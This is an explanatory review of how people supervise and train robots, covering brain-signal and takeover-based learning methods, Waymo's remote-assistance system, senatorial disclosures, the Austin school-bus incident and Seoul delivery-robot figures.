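*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes. A decoder estimated the probability, p, of an error signal, and the learner received 1 − p in addition to a simple task reward. For most people, the decoder was right 70% to 90% of the time without calibration, but for some it was barely better than chance.

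Late in training, a simulated arm succeeded in 39% of attempts with the brain signals, 54% with a detailed handwritten reward and none with the simple reward alone. Results varied widely between runs. The brain signals were recorded beforehand, so nobody was reacting to the simulated arm, and the result does not show how well the method would work with a live supervisor.

NEURO-LOOP uses a headband that shines infrared light into the forehead to measure changes in blood flow. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recorded 25 people as they watched or controlled a simulated arm and two video games. They scored how well decoders classified behaviour as good or bad from these recordings, using F1, which combines missed and false detections. Guessing would score 0.50.

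| Whose signals the decoder read | F1, watching the arm | F1, average of all six conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People whose data had helped to train it | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| A new person | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| A new person, after calibration | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Calibration used about a fifth of a person's data from a task lasting two to five minutes, so it took at most about a minute of recording. Even after calibration, the decoder was only slightly better than guessing. The blood-flow signal also lags by five to seven seconds, during which a robot moving at walking pace would travel seven to ten metres, not counting any network delay.

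A follow-up, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), used recordings from 21 people to train a simulated arm. The arm learned faster when the decoded signal was used to adjust action values than when it trained on the same robot data without the signal. Using the signal to adjust the reward made little or no difference. The signal helped only early in training, and the benefit shrank as the researchers added errors to the decoder's output. A new user's signals, which are harder to decode, might therefore help very little.

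The training method is also circular. The researchers labelled the arm's actions by comparing them with those of policies that already performed well, then trained the decoder to predict these labels. The researchers acknowledge in the 2026 paper that the labels may not match what the participants thought. Nobody has a policy that performs well at politeness to supply such labels, and if they did, the robot could use that policy directly.

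### Nothing to press, but still something to watch

A person who gives feedback through their face or brain has no hands-on steps but just as many watched steps.

Santaniello and colleagues measured workload with NASA-TLX. Participants rated watching as less demanding than controlling in nearly every category, and described watching the two games as "boring". They always did the watching tasks first, so tiredness may have raised the ratings for controlling. The study did not compare silent watching with watching and pressing a key, so it does not show how much effort a passive channel saves.

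A reward of 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability of an error-related potential, would treat inattention as approval, as RLIF does, because a supervisor who has stopped watching produces no such potential. If p were 0.05 while the supervisor wasn't watching, the robot would earn 0.95 for cutting in front of a pram. A system that reads facial expressions could ignore a blank face, but it would then learn nothing from it.

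### Corrections in words

Speech might let a supervisor correct a robot without a keyboard or a headset. Most of the evidence concerns robot arms, which people have corrected with phrases such as "no, to the right". For navigation, the closest experiment is *Language and Sketching* (2023), in which 15 people directed a mobile robot by using a joystick, by updating its targets on a screen, or by combining text, speech and sketches. They found the combination about as intuitive as the joystick. However, their words directed only the current trip and did not train the policy, so the study cannot show whether spoken corrections improve learning or reduce workload.

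### Choosing an interface

The best-supported lesson is to collect all comparisons on one display and then check the trained robot from the position of the nearest pedestrian. Two studies, with 31 and 24 people, support this, but both used simulated robots. A team that can afford only overhead video could use it to compare routes and ask people on the ground to set the passing distance.

Direction keys are worth trying when a supervisor can see which way the robot should move but not how far. The evidence for them comes from one study of 15 students. The interface should also let supervisors undo a wrong press, a feature that study did not test. Letting trainers name a better action has shown promise, but so far only in simulation.

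Facial expressions and brain signals are not yet good enough to replace a button. A team that uses them should check that the supervisor is watching, for example with eye tracking, and discard the signal when the supervisor looks away. No experiment described here tested that safeguard.

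## Training on physical robots

Besides giving feedback, the supervisor of a physical robot usually has to prevent accidents and put the robot back on course after each failure. Companies that test robots already pay people to do this. If the robot can learn from the record of when those people stepped in, the feedback requires no extra attention.

### Learning from disengagements

*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) used as human feedback only the moments when a person switched the autonomy off. The person followed a small wheeled robot along pavements with a remote control, and disengaged the autonomy when the robot hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. They then steered it back onto the pavement and switched the autonomy on again. In six hours the robot covered 17.4 kilometres with 1,926 disengagements, about one every 11 seconds.

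LaND does not copy the person's steering. It trains a neural network to predict, from a camera image and a planned sequence of steering commands, how likely the autonomy is to be off at each future step. The robot considers thousands of sequences and looks for the one with the lowest cost:

Σₕ ( d̂ₕ + α ‖aₕ − g‖² )

Here d̂ₕ is the predicted probability of being disengaged at step h, aₕ is the steering command, g is the direction of the goal, and α sets how much the goal matters. The robot carries out the first command and then plans again. In training, once a person disengages the robot, it counts as disengaged for the rest of the sequence, so the planner penalizes early disengagements more than late ones. In a plan of eight steps, a disengagement predicted with certainty at step 3 adds a penalty of 6, and one at step 7 adds a penalty of 2.

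LaND drove an average of 87.5 metres per disengagement on 2.3 kilometres of new pavement, compared with 13.4 metres for behaviour cloning and 2.0 metres for a reinforcement-learning method that had earlier taught a car to follow a lane. Over the whole distance, that is about 26 disengagements for LaND and 172 for behaviour cloning.

The experiment is good evidence that a robot can learn from disengagement records, but it does not show that a robot learns more from disengagements than it would from good demonstrations. All three methods learned from the same recordings, which came mostly from robots driving themselves, so the cloning policy had little skilled human driving to copy. Kahn and colleagues also had to rebuild the car's method without its original code.

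Kahn and colleagues also tested whether LaND keeps improving. After further training on data from another 1.3 kilometres, the distance per disengagement on that same stretch rose from 101 to 218 metres. This means disengagements fell from about 13 to 6, which could be due to chance.

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) trained a car to follow a lane. The car's reward was its forward speed, and each run ended when the safety driver took over, so the total reward reflected how far the car drove without help. After 11 training runs, which took 15 minutes and covered 195.5 metres, it drove a 250-metre private road with no takeovers, while a car that only drove straight ahead needed 11 takeovers.

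The safety driver could also delete a run that had ended for an unrelated reason, such as another driver wanting to use the road, which kept some misleading takeovers out of the training data. The car drove slowly, because a run also ended if it exceeded 10 kilometres an hour, and the test used the same road as the training. Kendall and colleagues point out that the training signal weakens as the car improves, because takeovers become rare. Even then, the driver has to keep watching. Kahn and colleagues call constant monitoring "both tedious and costly" and suggest that the robot should learn when to ask for monitoring.

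### Tuning a planner instead of learning to drive

Conventional navigation software can already steer a robot around obstacles. Its settings, such as top speed and obstacle clearance, suit some places better than others, and adjusting them normally takes an expert. *APPLI* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) used takeovers to adjust eight of these settings.

With the default settings, their wheeled robot got stuck in two tight places on an obstacle course and drove slowly or jerkily in two others. In each place, one of the researchers stopped the robot, drove it back to where the trouble had begun and then drove that stretch properly. For each of these four short drives, the method finds the settings θ that bring the planner's commands closest to the person's:

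θ = argmin Σ ‖a − G(x; θ)‖

where a is the person's command in situation x and G(x; θ) is the planner's. A classifier learns to recognize the four kinds of place from the robot's sensors. When its confidence is below 0.8, the robot returns to the default settings.

Four drives can be enough because each contains many commands and is used to set only eight numbers, while the planner still works out the steering. A network that turns images into motor commands must also learn to avoid obstacles and has far more numbers to set.

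| Measure | Default settings | Two takeovers, where the robot got stuck | All four takeovers | Full demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time on the training course | 134.0 s | 77.4 s | 70.6 s | 78.0 s |
| Time on a new course | 109.2 s | 71.0 s | 59.0 s | 62.0 s |
| Simulated courses significantly faster than with default settings | – | 6% | 44% | 33% |

Each time is an average of five runs, with a run counted as 200 seconds if the robot got stuck. The full demonstration may have done worse than the four takeovers because the researcher drove more cautiously than the planner in the easy places.

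The column with two takeovers represents an inattentive supervisor, who would rescue a stuck robot but might not notice a slow one. Leaving out the other two takeovers made the robot only 7 to 12 seconds slower on the physical courses, but removed most of the benefit in the 300 simulated courses. Nobody was distracted in the experiment, so it shows the effect of missing those takeovers, not how often a tired person would miss them.

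Some people would rather not drive a moving robot, so in *APPLE* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) the person scores it instead. One of the researchers followed the robot for about 30 minutes and pressed a button whenever it did badly. The system recorded a score twice a second and counted no press as approval. Like TAMER, APPLE predicts the score for each option, here five sets of planner settings, and uses the set with the highest predicted score. If only one set suits a narrow gap, four reliable scores are enough to identify it.

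APPLE's robot finished the training course in 75.2 seconds on average, compared with 79.8 for APPLI and 143.1 for the default settings. On a new course, the times were 83.9, 86.4 and 150.5 seconds, respectively. With five runs each, the improvement over the default is clear, but the small lead over APPLI could be due to chance.

APPLE still relied partly on takeovers, because four of its five sets of settings came from APPLI. Wang and colleagues found that APPLE usually fails to learn without a reasonably good set to start from. In their simulated tests, a program supplied 2.5 million scores. A person scoring once a second would need 29 days without a break to give that many. APPLE counts silence as approval, so it is as vulnerable to inattention as RLIF. Wang and colleagues call scoring less demanding than driving, but they did not measure workload, and the person giving the feedback was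 one of the researchers.

### PVP4Real: seven minutes of supervision

In the PVP4Real experiments, Peng and colleagues trained policies that directly set a robot's speed and rate of turn. The method extends Proxy Value Propagation, and training began without a reward or prior learning.

In the first task, a wheeled delivery robot had to drive along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, past obstacles and people walking about. Five times a second, the policy received the last five colour and depth images, each reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. A person watched and took over with a joystick when necessary.

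In the second task, the wheeled robot and a four-legged one each learned to follow a person around an empty car park at a distance of about four metres. Separate software found the person in the camera image, and the policy received only the position and size of a box around them. The four-legged robot therefore never learned from raw images.

Training took 2,000 steps per task, or about seven minutes of supervision. Hardware and computation delays extended this to as much as 15 minutes. For comparison, Peng and colleagues trained another policy to copy about 2,000 steps of human demonstration. The tables list the success rates in 20 trials of each subtask.

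| Driving along the corridor (wheeled robot) | PVP4Real | Copying demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving straight | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Avoiding a walking person | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Stopping for a person who suddenly appears | 1.00 | 0.60 |

| What the followed person does | PVP4Real, wheeled | Copying, wheeled | PVP4Real, four-legged | Copying, four-legged |
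| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walks straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Curves left | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Curves right | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Turns sharply | Not reported | Not reported | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Stops suddenly | 0.85 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

As the theory of drift predicts, the copying policy got stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall. The difference between the two policies was clearest at the sharp turn. Neither policy had been trained on one, but the copying policy also had few examples of what to do after the robot lost sight of the person, while the takeovers included such moments.

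On the robots, Peng and colleagues compared PVP4Real only with copying, which differed in both its data source and its learning method. The results are strong evidence for the combination of takeovers and learning rule, but they do not show whether a simpler takeover method, such as HG-DAgger, would have done as well. In a driving simulator, PVP4Real needed less help than Proxy Value Propagation, but the help came from a program rather than a person.

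Success in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 9 of 20, is very unlikely to be chance. But a 90% success rate is still far below what a robot needs on a pavement, since it gives only a 35% chance of getting past ten people in a row. The perfect record in the emergency stops is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Peng and colleagues do not report repeating the training on the robots, so a second seven-minute training run might have produced a better or worse policy.

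The corridor robot only had to reach the far end, and the car park was empty apart from the person in front. Peng and colleagues name longer trips to a chosen goal as a next step. They did not measure workload or count the hands-on steps on the physical robots. Seven minutes is too short to show how the method works with a tired supervisor.

### Takeovers that come late

A person who takes over a physical vehicle always does so a little late. *ChairNav* (2026), a method for adapting powered wheelchairs to their users, learned from 1,117 takeovers that contained only 0.48 hours of driving in total, or about a second and a half each. Reaction time, system delays and the chair's momentum all delay the correction, and the user may have been dissatisfied for some time before taking over.

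ChairNav applies each correction to the moments just before the supervisor took over. Predictive Preference Learning instead applies it to predicted future situations, which *ChairNav* reports does not work on physical wheelchairs. The advantage of using earlier moments is that they really happened, but the correction may still be wrong for them, since a swerve that was necessary at the last moment would be too sharp a second earlier.

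Other projects use similar feedback on robots that already have a trained policy. In *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026), an operator sees a pavement robot's planned path and intervenes if it looks unsafe or likely to fail. The system stores the planned path and the operator's path as a preference pair. *CHOP* (2026) trains on people's preferences among alternative paths, and the resulting improvement in obstacle avoidance carried over to a physical four-legged robot. *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) improved a wheeled robot with arms in about 30 minutes, with people intervening in less than 20% of the training.

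### Robots that rescue themselves

Many takeovers are routine rescues in which a person gets a stuck robot moving again. Navigation researchers have automated some of this work with *reset policies*. *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* notes that these policies take over after a collision or when a vehicle leaves its course. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) worked with a robot arm and tried to make the rescue start earlier.

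UniIntervene first learns a value V from recordings of successful and failed attempts. In a successful attempt, V should rise from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. In a failed one, it should stay near 0. While the arm works, UniIntervene estimates a risk score from the last eight changes in V:

R = (1 − V) × Σᵢ 0.9ⁱ (0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

where ΔVᵢ is the change i steps ago, with i running from 0 to 7. The value should rise by at least 0.005 a step, and R adds up the shortfalls, giving recent ones more weight. The rescue begins when R reaches zero. Suppose V is now 0.4. If it has been rising by 0.02 a step, R is about −0.05 and the arm carries on. If it has been falling by 0.02 a step, R is about 0.09 and the rescue begins.

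The rescue has three steps:

1. UniIntervene searches a memory of earlier difficulties for the one most like the present situation.
2. It retrieves a better situation that the arm reached later in the same attempt.
3. A separate policy moves the arm towards that situation.

A person can still take over if this fails. Across five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, people controlled 14.6% of the training steps, compared with 34.3% under HIL-SERL, a method that relies on a person for every rescue. The final policies succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts, compared with 81 of 100 for HIL-SERL, a difference that could be due to chance.

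*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSERL, which compares the arm's position with a single recorded demonstration instead of predicting a value. If the arm strays more than two centimetres from the demonstrated path, AutoSERL moves it back to a point further along the path. If the arm stops making progress near the object, AutoSERL backs it away and replays part of the demonstration. Once the arm succeeds with fewer than ten of these interventions, AutoSERL stops intervening.

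After 8 to 45 minutes of training, AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 attempts at each of six tasks. The objects always started in the same place in these tests, and people still labelled each training attempt as a success or failure. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one demonstration is not enough when a task can go wrong in many different ways.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the October successor to UniIntervene, learns during training which of three controllers should move the arm. One is the policy in training, another steers the arm back to a demonstrated path, and the third follows a program of movements for the task. The system regularly runs the policy unaided to measure its improvement. Lin and colleagues compared the methods on five tasks.

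| Method | Steps under human control | Final success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HIL-SERL | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| AutoSERL | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.8% | 89.7% |

The human share fell almost to zero because programs provided the help. On average, the arm still had assistance in 56% of its training steps. When Lin and colleagues removed the task program, the success rate fell to zero in both tasks they tested. Some of the human work may therefore have shifted from operating the joystick to preparing the program, and the count doesn't include that preparation.

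These percentages also depend on factors other than the method. In the whiteboard-wiping task, people controlled 30.5% of HIL-SERL's steps in the first UniIntervene paper and 63.1% in the second. The 0.8% covers only steps in which a person controlled the robot. Lin and colleagues also keep a person ready to override the robot if it becomes unsafe, and that person has to watch it. They did not measure watched steps or workload, so the operator may have had to pay attention during many more steps.

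### What rescues around pedestrians would require

On a busy pavement, UniIntervene would share Reward-DAgger's problem of distinguishing waiting from being stuck. Suppose our delivery robot stops to let a crowd pass and V stays at 0.4 for eight steps. R is then about 0.02, above the threshold, so the robot would start a needless rescue. The training labels rise with time in a successful attempt, even while the arm is still, but this does not solve the problem because the value network uses the current view and cannot distinguish the first second of a wait from the tenth.

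The predicted value would also have to fall before anyone was in danger. UniIntervene learned to recognize trouble partly from failed attempts, which do little harm when a robot arm drops an eggplant. Researchers can't let a robot hit pedestrians to collect similar data, so a robot trained mostly on successful trips might predict steady progress until it drove in front of somebody.

The rescue would also have to be safe. A robot arm can return to a position that worked before because a slot on a workbench stays where it is, but a gap in a crowd may have closed by the time the robot retrieves it from memory. A path from an old demonstration may now run through a person. The robot would have to check every rescue against where people are about to be, and have somewhere harmless to stop if no rescue was safe.

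Deng and colleagues tested only a robot arm at a table. They warn that a poor value estimate can trigger a rescue too early or too late, and they still want people to handle rare and unsafe failures. On a pavement, those failures leave the least time to react, so a person who uses the time saved by automatic rescues to do something else would be badly placed to handle them.

Simulating only the pedestrians is one way to gather failures safely. *Incremental Residual Reinforcement Learning Toward Real-World Learning for Social Navigation* (2026) describes long training sessions with physical pedestrians as "highly impractical", since they take up the pedestrians' time as well as the supervisor's. Instead, a physical robot trained for 100 runs among virtual pedestrians, whose positions the system projected into its surroundings, and met people only in tests. The robot could hit a virtual pedestrian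 without hurting anyone, but these pedestrians did not react to it, so it could not learn to negotiate with them.

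## Records from robotaxis and delivery robots in service

Robotaxis and delivery robots already travel among the public with no staff beside them. The companies have remote staff and mostly rely on the vehicle to request help, which makes these fleets robot-gated. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explains that Aurora's remote staff can send a driverless truck information or advice but cannot drive it. A truck that gets no answer has to reach safety by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway.

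### How a Waymo car gets an answer

Waymo runs robotaxis in several US cities. Its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, explained its remote assistance in a letter to Senator Edward Markey:

1. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question, and the system finds a free agent with the right training.
2. The car stays in control and keeps working on the problem. In the vast majority of cases it finds its own answer before the agent replies.
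3. Otherwise the agent sends a fact about the scene or suggests a path. On average, this takes "a matter of seconds" from the request.
4. The car uses the advice or rejects it. In one case that Waymo filmed, a car put off taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.
5. The agent returns to a shared pool and takes the next request, which may come from any car.

Nobody watches a particular car between requests. The shared pool of agents also saves time, because no car has to wait for a busy agent while another agent is idle.

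Some of the human agents' work has little to do with navigation. They check whether a cabin is clean, and a specialist team handles collisions, police and towing. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

### What 70 agents can cover

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives enough figures to work out how much attention the fleet could have used. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Each week the vehicles drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides. The agents' time on duty comes to

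70 × 7 × 24 × 3,600 ≈ 42.3 million seconds a week

Waymo's remote staffing comes to at most about 10.6 seconds of an agent's time per mile, or 106 seconds per ride. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, a safety driver would spend 180 seconds on each mile, so remote staffing takes at most about 6% of the time a safety driver would. These figures exclude roadside crews and other support staff.

This is not an intervention rate, because it includes the time agents spend waiting. The number of requests depends on how long each one takes and how busy the agents are, and Waymo has published neither. All three rows of this table fit the published figures:

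| Agent's time per request | Share of time agents are busy | Requests a week | Miles per request | Requests per ride |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 s | 50% | 2.1 million | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 30 s | 50% | 710,000 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 60 s | 20% | 140,000 | 28 | 0.35 |

The true number could also lie outside this range. A request that the car resolves by itself may take almost none of an agent's time, so there could be many more than the first row suggests. The calculation doesn't show how many answers changed what a car did.

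Waymo's staffing may have changed since February, when it served six cities. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that by September it operated in 13 metropolitan areas and did not disclose its fleet size. McNamara writes that software improvements have materially reduced requests per mile. However, The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared to handle. Expansion into new cities could therefore increase requests per mile.

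Weekly averages also don't show the busiest minutes. Waymo plans its staffing by city and time of day. Zoox, another robotaxi company, tracks how busy its staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Reducing availability should help when requests build up slowly, but it can do less when many vehicles fail at once, for example because of a sudden street closure.

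### What seven companies disclosed

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox in February 2026. He asked how often their vehicles used remote assistance and how often a person's input changed the vehicle's plan. None of the seven companies disclosed how often staff intervene, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

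Waymo called the numbers trade secrets and argued that a raw count of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since the cars resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility objected that companies have no standard way of counting, so their figures could mislead. These objections to comparing raw counts are reasonable, but they apply less to Markey's second question, because counting the answers that changed a vehicle's plan would be more meaningful.

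Motional, which is developing robotaxis, came closest to giving a figure. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. Motional credits better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles. But these are shares of all requests, so they don't show how often the vehicles needed help. Suppose 90 of 100 requests in 2022 were about static obstacles. If the number of other requests stayed at 10, the total today would be about 11. If it rose to 940, the total would be 1,000, including 60 about static obstacles.

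The companies disclosed more about network delay, the time a message takes to travel between the vehicle and the agent. A dash means that Markey's report gives no figure.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, agents in the Philippines | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – |
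| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Markey's report argues that such delays could leave an agent giving outdated advice in a dangerous situation. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. The companies reply that the vehicle avoids collisions by itself and does not need an immediate answer. Network delay is probably a minor problem for the arrangement they describe. If a request takes ten seconds and the message takes a quarter of a second each way, the network accounts for 5% of the wait. The rest is the time a person needs to pick up the request, understand the scene and reply.

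Delay matters more when a person drives remotely. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. Tesla lets staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour, and did not disclose its delays. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February had used it only in training.

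The investigation found no federal standards for remote assistance. In March, Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate the companies' practices, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### A wrong answer beside a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a vehicle equipped with an automated driving system passed a school bus that had stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so the law required drivers in both directions to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident.

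An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its stop arms out. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed, but there was no crash.

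The car acted correctly until it received the answer. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but he argues in his report that this case casts doubt on their claim. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors, as it did with the cyclist, but it can less easily check the answer to a question it asked because it was unsure. If no child was in the road, the sensors would also have shown no imminent collision on the path past the bus.

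The report also raises questions about whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether network delay was to blame. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The agent was in Michigan rather than overseas, and the bus was standing still with its signals on, so a delay of a fraction of a second is an unlikely explanation.

On 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the incident, Waymo changed its software to address cases where its cars slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on. The company said its cars now did better than human drivers in such situations. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo also announced a recall but refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

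By early January, the Austin school district had counted about two dozen incidents. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) quotes the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that none of them involved a collision and that Waymo was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The January case can't show whether that is true, since five other vehicles passed the same bus. A fair test would compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers pass a stopped bus when they meet one. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB has since begun investigating another pass, which happened on 25 March.

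### The agents' working day

Unlike the participants in the fleet experiments, remote agents work full shifts:

| Company | Shift | Breaks and fatigue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, three or four days a week | Lunch and other breaks away from the desk; time off for fatigue |
| May Mobility | About 8 hours | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work | Two 15-minute breaks, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
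| Waymo | Typically 9 hours, including nights | Agents can log out when tired, and the system reassigns their work |

Vigilance can decline within 75 minutes, as it did in Mackworth's experiment, but most of these agents wait for requests instead of watching continuously. The more relevant risk may be that they take longer to understand a scene after a quiet period, or answer too quickly during a busy one.

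Waymo assesses its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional measures how long it takes to connect and resolve a request. Measuring speed keeps waits short but also gives agents a reason not to double-check their decisions. Waymo gives its agents a reason to be careful by withdrawing their certification immediately after a mistake and requiring retraining.

Waymo also has a wellness programme that assesses cognitive overload, but McNamara gives no results from it. The companies' figures show that a few people can cover many vehicles, but none of the seven companies' letters reports a workload score or shows how the error rate changes over a shift.

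### The robots that drive 99.2% of the way in Seoul

Delivery robots travel more slowly than cars, so a mistake usually does less harm, but each delivery also earns less money to pay for supervision. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports on a service in the Gangnam district of Seoul. Woowa Brothers, which runs the Baemin delivery platform, stated that the robots covered 99.2% of the distance without human help. The headline wrongly describes this as a share of journeys, and the figure does not come from an independent study.

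Woowa Brothers began its robot delivery service in February 2025 with four robots and now has more than 20, which together drive over 7,000 kilometres a month autonomously. Interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of what they were at first, and one operator can oversee more than 20 robots instead of two or three. The company did not say how many interventions a delivery needs now.

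A robot can drive nearly all of its distance by itself and still request help often, because robots tend to need help where they are barely moving. Suppose our delivery robot makes a one-kilometre trip at 1.4 metres per second and gets stuck at eight kerbs. Each time, an operator spends 30 seconds moving it one metre. The robot drives 99.2% of the distance by itself, but the operator is busy for four minutes of the 16-minute trip.

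The Seoul figures allow a similar calculation for the whole fleet. If the robots drive 7,000 kilometres a month by themselves, the other 0.8% of the distance, covered during interventions, is about 56 kilometres. If an average intervention covers five metres, there are about 11,000 a month, or one about every two minutes of the 14-hour service day. If it covers 50 metres, there is one about every 22 minutes. A single operator might struggle with the first rate but would have plenty of spare time with the second. Questions that an operator answers while the robot stands still would add to the work without changing the 99.2% figure.

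The number of robots per operator has risen about as much as interventions per delivery have fallen. If each robot makes as many deliveries an hour as before, an operator still handles roughly as many interventions an hour as at the start. Operators save time because they no longer watch the robots between interventions.

Woowa Brothers used to have operators watch every robot continuously, but its system now gives them a task only when a robot needs help. This change may itself have reduced interventions. Bogg and Birrell's participants often stepped in needlessly when they had only a few cars to watch, and Seoul's operators may have done the same with two or three robots. The fall to one-eighth therefore doesn't measure how much the robots' driving improved.

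Waiting in a queue for help also has a commercial cost. Sacra's *Queue Reliability Powers Ground Delivery* quotes an interview with two executives of Coco Robotics, another delivery company. They said it would be "not usable" if one operator watched ten robots and a stall by one of them added five minutes to the other orders.

### Whether the answers train the vehicles

Companies that receive thousands of requests for help a week could train on them, as LaND did on disengagements, but they have published little about whether they do.

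Motional is the most explicit about training on human feedback. Its agents approve the car's proposed plan or suggest another, and the company writes that these reviewed plans "can become high-confidence training data" intended to reduce the need for help. An approval would give the learner a positive example, while a different plan would give it a preference between two paths, much like the pairs in *From Imitation to Alignment*. Motional does not say how much of this data it has used or what difference it made.

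The other companies give less detail about how they use records of their agents' work. Aurora reviews recordings of its sessions to improve its product, which could mean retraining the software or redesigning the agents' screen. May Mobility adds its agents' proposals to the vehicle's log, but after the session it does not keep the raw data that was streamed to the agent. Waymo attributes its falling request rate to improvements in its driving system but does not say whether agents' answers contributed to them.

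Woowa Brothers is replacing separate programs for perception, planning and control with a single model that learns from driving data. *배민 배달로봇 '딜리', AI로 골목길 배우고 가상도로서 실력 검증* (류, 2026) reports on a talk by its engineers. About 82% of the video had come from the busiest 10% of roads, so the company began to favour footage of quiet alleys and unexpected events. The share of roads for which it has data rose from 13.7% to 28.2%. The article does not mention using operators' interventions to choose or label the footage, although an intervention would be an obvious sign of an unexpected event.

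Some evidence suggests that learned policies can reduce the need for help. Rojas (2026) reports in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that Serve Robotics, a US delivery company, replaced hand-written navigation rules with a learned policy and announced that interventions by supervisors fell by a third. Rojas does not say whether the training data included earlier interventions, or whether the old and new software ran on the same streets.

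If companies do train on agents' answers, they will need to check them first. Storing the "No" in Austin as a label would train a car to treat a bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms as safe to pass. A second agent could review a sample of answers, though this would use up some of the attention the system is meant to save. Reviewing answers can't reveal the mistakes a vehicle makes with high confidence, because it doesn't send a request for help in those cases. To find those mistakes, a company has to look at near misses, complaints and recordings of ordinary driving, such as the video from the Austin school buses.
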